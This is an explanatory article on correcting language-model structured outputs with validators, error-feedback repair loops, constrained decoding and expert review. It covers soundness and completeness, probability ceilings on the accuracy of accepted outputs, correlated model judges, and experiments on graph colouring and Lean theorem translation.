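# Correcting language-model outputs with validators, error feedback and expert review

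## The correction loop and its parts

Language models write a lot of text for other programs to read, such as JSON files (nested lists of named fields, commonly used to pass data between programs), server configurations, plans, source code and mathematical statements in a formal language. These structured artefacts must follow a grammar or schema exactly, and one missing bracket can stop the program that receives them. The usual way to fix a model's mistakes is a repair loop. A validator, meaning any program that accepts or rejects an artefact by fixed rules, checks the output. If it rejects the output, its error messages go back to the model in a new prompt and the model tries again. In many settings, a subject expert then reviews whatever passed.

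Loops of this kind are easy to build and good at removing the errors that the validator reports. It is harder to tell whether an accepted artefact is faithful, meaning that it conveys exactly what the source text or the user meant.

### The loop, step by step

The loop needs a request with its source text, a set of rules, a model, a validator for those rules and a limit on the number of repair rounds.

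1. Build a prompt from the request, the source text and, usually, the rules.
2. Have the model generate an artefact. This first generation is round zero.
3. Run the validator on the artefact. If it accepts, go to step 6.
4. If it rejects and the limit has run out, stop, and hand the last artefact and its errors to a person.
5. Otherwise add the rejected artefact and the validator's messages to the prompt, have the model generate again, and return to step 3.
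6. Pass the accepted artefact to a reviewer, who approves it, corrects it or sends it back with comments. Where nobody reviews, it goes straight to the program that will use it.

The messages in step 5 are the error feedback, sometimes called backprompting. A simpler design, resampling, leaves them out and draws fresh outputs from the original prompt until the validator accepts one. In both designs, the model receives the source text, while the validator typically receives only the artefact and the rules.

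Instructor, a Python library, packages steps 2 to 5 for developers. The developer writes the schema as a Python class, using a validation library called Pydantic, and sets a retry limit. Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* lists four steps: capture the validation errors, format them as feedback, add the feedback to the prompt, and ask again. The code in Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* appends the model's failed answer to the conversation, then adds a message that opens "Please correct the function call; errors encountered:" followed by the validator's text. Retries are off by default, and a limit of two allows three attempts in all. When the attempts run out, the library raises an exception that holds every failed output with its error. This is roughly what a person would need to take over, but the developer has to handle step 6.

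### What validators check

Validators differ enormously in how much they can establish. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Validator | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Broken syntax, such as an unclosed bracket | Everything about names, types and values |
| Schema checker | Missing required fields, wrong types, values outside a permitted list or range | A permitted value that is false; an item missing from a list of free length |
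| Type checker or compiler | Undefined names, a function called with the wrong kind of argument | What the program does when it runs |
| Test suite | Wrong behaviour on the inputs somebody chose | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Model checker | Any violation of a stated property in any reachable state of a model of the system | Properties nobody stated; differences between the model and the real system |
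| Proof checker | Any step of a proof that does not follow | Whether the theorem is the one its author meant |

The order is approximate. A compiler examines every line of a program, while a test suite examines only the lines its inputs reach, so each catches errors the other misses. The last two rows are there because of their coverage. A model checker explores every state of the model, and a proof can settle infinitely many cases at once.

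Even when a formal verifier checks the output, somebody has to write the specification, the formal statement of what the artefact must do. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) surveys systems in which a model writes a program and an external verifier certifies it, and notes that the guarantee holds against one specification. No proof can ensure that the specification matches what people wanted. The validator is also a program and may have bugs. Proof checkers can help with this too. The same survey describes how Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to derive a formally verified checker for plans.

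### Soundness and completeness

A validator is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. If *C* is the set of correct artefacts and *V* is the set the validator accepts, soundness means *V* ⊆ *C* and completeness means *C* ⊆ *V*. A false acceptance (a wrong artefact that passes) breaks soundness, and a false rejection (a correct artefact that fails) breaks completeness. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a validator that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, though neither validator is useful.

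"Sound" and "complete" cause confusion because their meanings depend on what a tool claims. A University of Washington lecture on static analysis, the checking of source code without running it, uses them as above, calling an analysis sound if it never misses a violation and complete if it never raises a false alarm. The terms swap meanings if a tool claims to find bugs instead of certifying their absence, so "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder," according to Smaragdakis, a computer scientist at the University of Athens.

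Soundness and completeness both depend on how "correct" is defined. A well-built schema checker is sound and complete for judging whether a file matches its schema. It is usually neither for judging whether the file is faithful to a source, because it accepts false values of the right type and rejects true values that the schema's designer did not foresee.

Test suites can also reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, particularly when a model writes them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models write test suites for programming tasks in one pass, without reasoning first, and ran the suites on solutions known to be correct or wrong. The suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct solutions, because the models had invented requirements that the task never stated. Wrong expected outputs caused most of the errors. When the experimenters replaced these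 with a reference program's outputs, the surviving suites still caught 94% of wrong solutions. A repair loop that used the uncorrected suites would have tended to introduce errors into correct programs.

Soundness and completeness also apply to the loop as a whole. If the validator is sound, the loop never returns a wrong artefact, however poor the model is. It may return nothing, however, because completeness depends on the model eventually producing an acceptable one.

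### Four kinds of error

Malformed output breaks the grammar or schema. This is the validator's home ground.

Well-formed but wrong output follows every rule but misstates the source. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", which a model recorded as "25 to 35". The value is a string, as the schema requires, so no schema check could catch the error.

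Invented content, usually called hallucination, is material that the source does not support. In another example, the source described a person as a country music artist, and the model returned "American country music artist". The person may be American, but that was not in the text.

Omission is the reverse case, in which the artefact leaves out material that is in the source. The hallucination taxonomy behind *HAD* (2025), a set of language models for detecting hallucinations, makes the same distinction. It separates "baseless information", which adds something the input lacks, from "information omission", which leaves out something the task needed. It classes structural faults separately from both.

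Model output can match the schema and still contain wrong values. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on 5,000 text records, each with a question, source passages and a schema. The median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time, but no model got more than 83.0% of individual values exactly right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of records but produced a completely correct object in only 48.6%. These results somewhat overstate the problem, because the scoring gave no credit for "United States" where the answer key had "American", or for a list in a different order. Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off wherever they could, and newer models with reasoning on may well do better. Still, the gap between matching the schema and getting the values right appeared in every model they tested, and a repair loop that checks only the schema cannot close it.

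### Why omissions are the hardest

Invented content is anything the artefact states that is not in the source. An omission is any fact in the source that the artefact needs but does not state. A wrong value is both, because the artefact states the false value and lacks the true one. A checker can find invented content by looking for each of the artefact's statements in the source. To find omissions, it needs a list of the facts the artefact should contain, which nobody has written down. Extracting that list from the source is the same task the model was doing when it left something out.

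Chen and colleagues make this argument about answer keys, where a reviewer can challenge an extra entry because it is on the page but has no text to challenge when an entry is missing. They planted both kinds of error and asked models to review the keys. The models found the extra entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. The detection rate for missing entries, minus the false-alarm rate on clean keys, was 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

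Model judges can still miss omissions when they have the source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made one deliberate change to each of a set of clinical notes, then gave model judges the consultation transcript and asked them to score the original and changed versions. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for removed facts. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not help much. Listing the facts that the transcript establishes, then looking for each one in the note, did help, but the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones.

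The evidence is mixed on whether people share this weakness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested human readers and models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that omission was the hardest error for both. However, Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Any check for omissions therefore needs a source for its list of expected content. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) sorts the checks in its own field by what they rely on, which can be a reference model written by a person, another language model, or a solver. With a solver, a tester can find out whether a constraint is present by setting a number it depends on to an extreme value and checking whether the solution changes, but the tester still has to have a constraint in mind.

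### A constructed example

The following case is made up for illustration. A company wants to turn its incident checklists into JSON, and one of them reads:

The steps for handling a database outage are, in order, to (1) page the on-call database engineer, (2) switch the site to read-only mode, (3) take a snapshot of the damaged disk before touching it, (4) restore last night's backup, and (5) check row counts, then lift read-only mode.

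The schema demands a title, a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and a list of at least one step, each with a number and an action. In round zero the model returns the title and four steps. It has dropped the snapshot and renumbered the rest. It has also left out the severity, sensibly enough, because the checklist gives none. The validator reports one error: the required field "severity" is missing. The model receives that message and in round one returns this:

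```json
{
  "title": "Database outage",
  "severity": "high",
  "steps": [
    {"number": 1, "action": "Page the on-call database engineer"},
    {"number": 2, "action": "Switch the site to read-only mode"},
    {"number": 3, "action": "Restore last night's backup"},
    {"number": 4, "action": "Check row counts, then lift read-only mode"}
  ]
}
```

The validator accepts the revised output, but the loop repaired the malformed draft by adding invented content, and the rejected draft was more faithful about severity. The dropped step triggered no error message because the schema accepts four steps as well as five, so an engineer who follows this file will restore the backup over the only copy of the damaged data.

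Nothing in the example is far-fetched. The first illustration in Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms* extracts a product from the text "Product: Pen, Price: -5" under a rule that the price must exceed zero. The feedback to the model is that the value should be greater than 0, and the source contains no such price. The model can satisfy the rule only by changing the number or making one up. (The sensible outcome would be to stop and ask someone about the price.)

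Better rules can fix part of this. The schema could permit an empty severity. Instructor also documents a validator that has access to the source. The model must support each claim with a quotation, and the validator rejects any quotation that does not occur word for word in the text. If this rule were applied to the checklist, the model would have nothing to quote in support of "high". The rule would not restore the omitted snapshot, because the model can still quote the source for each of the four remaining steps. To find an omission, the validator would have to check whether each step in the source appears in the artefact, and it only checks the artefact's claims against the source. If the checklist is numbered, a developer could compare the number of steps in the source and the artefact, but if it is in running prose, someone or something would first have to decide what counts as a step.

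### The LLM-Modulo architecture

The best-known general statement of the design comes from a group at Arizona State University that works on automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are good at guessing plans but bad at checking them, so a trustworthy system should use something other than the model to check the plans it guesses.

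In their loop, a language model generates output and a bank of critics evaluates it. Hard critics check correctness: whether each action is possible at its point in the plan, whether the timeline and resources are feasible, and whether unit tests pass. For plans in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, the hard critic can be VAL, an existing validator that checks a plan against a formal model of the domain. Soft critics evaluate style and fit with the user's preferences, and a language model may serve as one. Each critic may need the plan in its own notation, so a reformulator translates it, often with the model's help.

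A critic that rejects a plan may return only "try again", point out one error, or list all the errors. A constructive critic also proposes part of a better plan. A backprompt controller combines these responses into the next prompt. It may take the critics in turn, have a model summarise their responses, or vary the prompt so that the next guess comes from a different region of the space of possible plans. The loop ends once all the hard critics accept the plan.

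Soundness in this architecture comes entirely from the hard critics, and completeness from the model's ability to generate the right candidate. In the group's own experiments, with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks. When the experimenters disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved about 10%. Every plan the loop returned was valid in both versions, but in the disguised version it mostly returned no plan.

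People have two jobs in the scheme, both done before the loop starts. For each domain, an expert works with a language model to write down the actions, their preconditions and their effects, then approves the result for the hard critics to use. For each problem, the end user adds any details missing from the request. Nobody prompts the model by hand during the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that this would take too much of people's time and invite the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Similarly, a person who knows the answer can steer a model to it without meaning to. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, therefore asks three questions about any reported success with backprompting: whether a person or a program wrote the prompts, who certified the final answer, and whether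 the prompts added knowledge about the problem or merely told the model to try again.

Later results weaken the premise in the paper's title. In 2024 the group reported that GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocks World problems unaided and almost none of the disguised ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models much harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, and the best conventional planner solved 234. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that an unaided Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of problems from PlanBench, the Arizona group's own benchmark.

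This weakens the case against the models more than the case for an external check. Gemini 3.1 Pro still left 115 tasks without a valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on every output because a model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. The architecture's weaker spot is the domain model, which a language model helped to draft and an expert approved. VAL checks plans against that domain model, so if both overlooked a precondition, the hard critics will never reject a plan for violating it.

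### Blocking malformed output during generation

Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation, whereas repair corrects the output afterward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. Software compiles the schema into an automaton that tracks which tokens are allowed next. It excludes all the others before the model chooses, so the output matches the schema by construction.

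The large providers now sell this as a feature. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced it that August; the company's older JSON mode produced valid JSON but didn't guarantee that it matched a schema. Anthropic announced a beta version in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) and made it generally available in February 2026. Anthropic promises "No retries needed for schema violations" in its developer guide, *Structured outputs*, and the loop does become largely redundant for those errors.

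OpenAI warns that even in this mode, a refusal or an answer that hits the length limit can break the format. Providers also support only part of the schema language. AWS, for example, does not enforce number ranges or string lengths, so a rule such as "price above zero" still needs a validator.

The larger gap is that output can fit the schema and still have the wrong content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without the constraint. Schema validity, which had been as low as 78.6%, rose to 100% for all five. The constraint also fixed some content errors. Two models had been writing receipt prices as text, and when the constraint forced them to write numbers, the numbers were right. Other content errors remained. One task required function calls for a web search and an email, but the smallest model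 made only the search call. Its output passed because the schema required only that there be at least one call. Another model made both calls but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

A schema constraint adds little when a model already formats its output well. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already produced valid calls every time, and adding the constraint changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points. Singh and colleagues found that the accuracy of extracted values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points in the three models they tested both with and without the constraint.

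The constraint sometimes reduces accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of one large model, Hermes-4-405B, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. This is an extreme result from a single model. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of long and deeply nested schemas, also found that accuracy can decline, and suggests a plausible reason. A model working from a prompt can omit a field it cannot fill, or leave it empty, and get the rest right, but under the constraint it has to produce the full structure. OpenAI's version requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants to permit a blank must add "null" to the allowed values. Without "null", the model would have invented the severity in the checklist above in round zero, and a reviewer would have had no rejected draft showing that the field was once empty.

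## What a loop can guarantee when its validator makes mistakes

Few validators are sound when "right" means faithful to the source, so for most loops it is more useful to ask how often an accepted output is wrong. A simple probability calculation shows how this rate depends on both the model and the validator.

### The chance that an accepted output is right

Let *p* be the chance that a generated candidate is right. Let *a* be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong candidates that the validator passes, and *r* the false-rejection rate, the share of right candidates that it turns down. A candidate is right and passes with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The chance that an accepted output is right is therefore

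*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*).

This is Bayes' rule, and Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same expression for a loop that resamples until something passes.

The formula above does not depend on the number of retries. If each candidate is an independent draw, the tenth is as likely to be right as the first, and the validator is as likely to misjudge it. Let *s* be the formula's denominator, the chance that any one candidate passes. The loop then accepts an output within *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and it needs 1/*s* attempts on average. More retries make the loop more likely to return something, but what it returns is no more likely to be right. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) multiplies the probability of accepting an output within *n* attempts by the probability that an accepted output is right, which gives the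 chance of delivering a right output within *n* attempts. As *n* grows, this product approaches the value of the formula above.

The formula is easier to use as odds. Before validation, the odds that a candidate is right are *p* to 1 − *p*. Acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/*a* only once, however long the loop runs. If *a* is zero, the validator is sound and an accepted output is certain to be right. If *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, the multiplier is 1 and acceptance leaves the odds unchanged. Schema checks come close to this when they are used to test faithfulness. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, nearly every wrong object that GPT-5.4 produced matched the schema.

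False rejections do less harm, provided *a* is near zero and the loop can try again. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers are often in this position. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on validators used in training, reports that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right. But in an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were also right, and most of those had failed because of language, formatting or notation. Acceptance also varied widely with the settings, from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers across four configurations.

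When a loop allows no second attempt, a correct output that the validator rejects is lost. Iyengar used a language model to judge a coding agent's fixes for real software issues. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the fixes that the judge accepted cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The result above holds for repeated attempts at one task. Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, however, more retries make the accepted outputs worse.

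Suppose that half the tasks have *p* = 0.9 and half have *p* = 0.1, and that the validator has *a* = 0.2 and *r* = 0. On the first attempt at an easy task, the loop accepts a right output 90% of the time and a wrong one 2% of the time. On a hard task, the figures are 10% and 18%. Across all tasks, the first attempt delivers a right output for 50%, a wrong one for 10% and nothing for 40%.

With unlimited retries, the validator eventually accepts an output for every task. The accepted output is right for 98% of easy tasks (0.9/0.92) and 36% of hard ones (0.1/0.28), or about 67% of tasks overall.

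If a reviewer then catches 70% of wrong outputs and passes every right one, about 10% of all tasks still end with an approved wrong output and 67% with an approved right one. So about 13% of approved outputs are wrong.

| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Nothing accepted | Wrong, as share of accepted | Wrong, as share of approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 16.7% | 5.7% |
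| 2 | 57.2% | 16.6% | 26.2% | 22.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 29.9% | 11.3% |
| Unlimited | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 33.2% | 13.0% |

Easy tasks pass almost immediately, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where an output that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. The second attempt adds 7.2 points of right outputs and 6.6 of wrong ones, while all attempts after the fifth together add 3.5 points of right outputs and 6.2 of wrong ones. An output that needed many attempts should therefore be trusted less than one that passed straight away. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also found this in mathematical reasoning, where human experts rechecked accepted answers and found a larger share wrong on problems that had needed more attempts.

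Real workloads can be this uneven. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per try on 128 competition problems from MATH. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give at least one right answer on 96% of them. With the measured success rates, the share is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

A short trial can hide the effects of a validator's mistakes. Iyengar proves that after *n* attempts, a loop falls short of one with the same false rejections but no false acceptances by at most *n* times the average false-acceptance rate. This gap is small when *n* and the rate are both small. Dorner and colleagues show that early gains also don't indicate the highest accuracy a loop can reach. Two of their validators gave similar accuracy at first, but their results diverged as the loop became more selective.

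### The ceiling in tests on code

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) raised hopes for large-scale retrying by giving a fairly weak model 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 56% of them, against 15.9% with one attempt and 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. This count assumes that any fix that passes the project's tests is correct. On MATH, which has no such tests, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. Majority voting and learned scoring models often failed to pick out the right answer, and the larger of their improvements over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

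In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured what happens when the tests are weak. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python tasks with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same tasks. They used the original tests as the validator and the extended tests to determine whether a solution was correct. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted them to whole numbers, but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

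Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. For many of the weaker models, even accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right output a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of up to 8, ignoring the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. In the mixed case above, the same penalty makes a single attempt the best choice. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts. When the penalty was low, some models benefited from many more attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why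 those models differed.

They attribute the low numbers to the mixture of easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a measured case fairly close to the constructed one, they estimated *p* = 0.87 on 58% of tasks, *p* = 0.13 on the rest, and *a* = 0.25. With those values, the formula gives 56% right and 11% wrong outputs after one attempt, and 72% right and 28% wrong with unlimited retries.

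The term "false positive rate" can mean two things. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Iyengar reanalysed their samples and calculated *a*, the share of wrong outputs that pass, which rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both trends can occur together. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong outputs pass, 12% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong outputs pass, 3% of the accepted outputs are wrong. *a* probably rises because a strong model's mistakes are near misses, which a handful of tests won't expose. Since *a* depends on the model as well as the validator, a developer who switches to a better model has to measure *a* again.

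Stroebl and colleagues tested only old models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models, Code Llama and CodeGen. Iyengar found the same ordering after running 80,403 programs on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, but those programs came from Llama 3 and Gemma models of the same period. The ceiling follows from algebra, so it applies to any model. It matters less when *p* is close to 1, because the ceiling is then also close to 1, almost regardless of the validator. A current model would probably get most HumanEval tasks right on the first try, so the ceiling now matters mainly on tasks that current models still often fail.

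### What a rejection is worth

Better models also change the meaning of a rejection. Let *e* be the share of outputs reaching a checker that are wrong, *m* the checker's false-acceptance rate and *f* its false-rejection rate. The checker, which may be a person or a program, rejects *e*(1 − *m*) of the outputs correctly and (1 − *e*)*f* of them by mistake. The share of rejections that are real errors is

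*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) use this relation in *Beyond Compilation* to explain the result of an audit of formal mathematical statements. An older model rejected work by two newer models 54 times, but only 4 of those rejections identified real errors.

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct outputs (*f*) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (*m*). If 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it rejects 270 wrong outputs and 70 correct ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 wrong outputs and 99 correct ones, and the share falls to 8% because the same checker has fewer errors to find. More than half of its rejections are mistakes whenever the proportion of wrong outputs, *e*, is below *f*/(1 − *m* + *f*), which is 10% for this checker.

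Such a checker still has some use. At *e* = 1%, out of 1,000 outputs, it passes one wrong output and 891 correct ones, which cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.1%. But it also raises eleven false alarms for every real error it catches. A person can dismiss a false alarm, whereas a repair loop responds by changing a correct output. Even if the loop repaired all 9 rejected wrong outputs perfectly, damaging 9 of the 99 rejected correct ones would undo the gain. For at least half the rejections to be real at *e* = 1%, *f* would have to fall to about 0.9%. As models improve, checkers' false rejection rates therefore need to fall roughly in proportion to the models' error rates, and a checker that worked well with an older model may do net harm with a newer one.

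*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) asked 12 models to check medical physics calculations, half of them correct and half with one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. Nusrat calculates that if 1% of real calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the other seven models' alarms would be genuine when they saw only the final result. At that error rate, even a checker that caught 96.7% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct calculations would be right in only about a fifth of its alarms. Most of the planted errors were large, so these figures might be worse for subtler ones.

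### Where the assumptions break

The calculations so far treat retries as independent, but a repair loop gives the model its rejected artefact and the validator's messages, so *p* and *a* can change from round to round. A message that points to the real mistake raises *p*. But messages also show the model what will pass, which can raise *a*, as when the model in the incident checklist invented a severity because the schema required one. The algebra can't be used to determine which effect is larger. Plain resampling is not perfectly independent either, since a model may keep producing near-copies of one answer. Iyengar's formula doesn't account for this and may be misleading when the number of samples is large.

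A language-model checker can also become more lenient when it sees the history. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) compared models checking worked solutions with and without an earlier audit and repair in the prompt. In three models, the history lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points and detection of real errors by 0.3 to 1.6 points. This trade-off was favorable here because about four in five of the original false alarms were fabrications. A checker that was already too lenient would benefit less.

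A more serious problem arises when the validator misses the same errors as the model. Coding agents often write a program first and then the tests for it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. A simple remedy is for the loop to generate the tests before the model has seen any code.

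The mixed case also implicitly assumes that the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong outputs that the validator has already passed. A reviewer's catch rate may be higher for wrong outputs in general, because they include obvious errors that the validator would remove. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the wrong outputs that pass the validator, 23% of approved outputs are wrong instead of 13%. Expert reviewers also disagree with one another, so no single rate describes them all.

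Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each pass 10% of wrong outputs would jointly pass 1% if their errors were independent, but 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that correlation among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the three chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

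Hossain and colleagues convert correlation into an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had *ρ* = 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were worth 1.4, but their majority vote was still the most accurate, because the effective number measures how much evidence the votes carry and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

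Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. Errors were much less correlated between frontier models and small open models, with a correlation of 0.07.

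Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones. On MATH-500, a smaller set of the same competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Going from one vote to nine lowered the ceiling on 61% of problems, though the average ceiling hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes were less uniform, and using nine votes raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 points.

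A developer also cannot infer which errors a model will miss as a checker from the errors it makes in its own work. Nusrat deliberately left a correction for distance out of a radiotherapy calculation. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted at least 16 of 20 worksheets that omitted it. Claude Opus 5.5 included it in all 20 of its own calculations and caught the omission in every worksheet, but when it saw only the final results, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones.

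## Experiments on whether error messages help more than fresh attempts

A repair loop gives the model error messages and another attempt, which would help even if the prompt stayed the same. Comparing a repair loop with a single attempt therefore doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra attempts. A fair test compares error feedback with resampling, using the same number of model calls for each.

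Whether error feedback appears to help can depend on the baseline. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave a small coding model up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. When the retry prompts included its failed program and the real test output, the model solved 68.8% of the tasks, 12.2 points more than with a single attempt. When the retries only repeated the original prompt, it solved 74.9%.

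### Graph colouring with GPT-4

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) was an early test by the Arizona State group behind LLM-Modulo. The group generated 100 graphs of 10 to 17 nodes and asked GPT-4 to colour each with as few colours as possible, giving connected nodes different colours. A short program can check a colouring perfectly, so the experiment had a sound validator. Where repeated attempts were allowed, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds after its first answer.

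| Procedure | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 |
| Loop in which GPT-4 checks its own answers | 1 |
| Loop with a sound checker that returns only pass or fail | about 40 |
| Loop with a sound checker that returns one error | about 40 |
| Loop with a sound checker that returns every error | about 40 |
| 15 independent samples, filtered by the sound checker | 40 |

Self-checking failed because the loop had no reliable signal to stop. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of the 100 runs, but as the checker it approved none of them. In 39 of those runs it reported conflicts that did not exist, and the loop went on to a wrong answer. The remaining run counted as correct only because GPT-4 produced the correct colouring in the final round. GPT-4 approved answers in four runs, all of them wrong. In a separate test on 100 correct colourings, it accepted two.

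False criticism did little harm when the sound checker decided when to stop. Stechly and colleagues rescored the self-checking runs as if that checker had ended them at the first correct colouring, and the score was again 40%, even though GPT-4 had written all the feedback and much of it was false. GPT-4 did act on the messages. After a message about one conflicting pair of nodes, it gave the two nodes different colours 94% of the time, and it did so equally often when the experimenters deliberately flagged a pair that had no conflict. Changing a node's colour to fix one conflict can easily create another with a different neighbour, which may be why following the advice brought the model no closer to a solution.

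These scores come from one 2023 model on one kind of puzzle and are now out of date. Several of the 2026 models in Nusrat's medical physics tests were far better checkers. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the loops ran at temperature 0 and the 15 samples at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random a model's choices are). The experiment is still useful because it separates a validator's two jobs in a loop, deciding when to stop and giving advice, and all of the measured gain came from deciding when to stop.

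### Theorem statements in Lean

A much stronger model produced the same tie. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, had DeepSeek V4-Pro translate 186 textbook theorems from English into Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean rejects a statement with a type error, such as an unknown name, but it has no access to the English, so it accepts a well-formed statement of the wrong theorem.

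The experimenters therefore checked whether Lean accepted each output and whether the output had the right meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the meaning against a reference translation. Each retry method was allowed about four calls. The repair loop returned Lean's errors for up to three rounds, and resampling drew four candidates and kept the first that Lean accepted.

| Method | Accepted, right meaning | Accepted, wrong meaning | Rejected, right meaning | Rejected, wrong meaning |
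|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95 | 16 | 61 | 14 |
| Error feedback | 131 | 10 | 41 | 4 |
| Resampling | 131 | 11 | 37 | 7 |

Both methods raised the number of fully correct statements from 95 to 131. Each also rescued 23 of the 61 outputs whose only fault was a type error. The exact match is partly luck, since the confidence interval for that rescue rate runs from 27% to 50%. Sixteen statements kept a type error under every method Dai and colleagues tried, all because the model had used a plausible but nonexistent name for something in Lean's mathematical library. An error message can report that a name is unknown, but it does not supply the right one.

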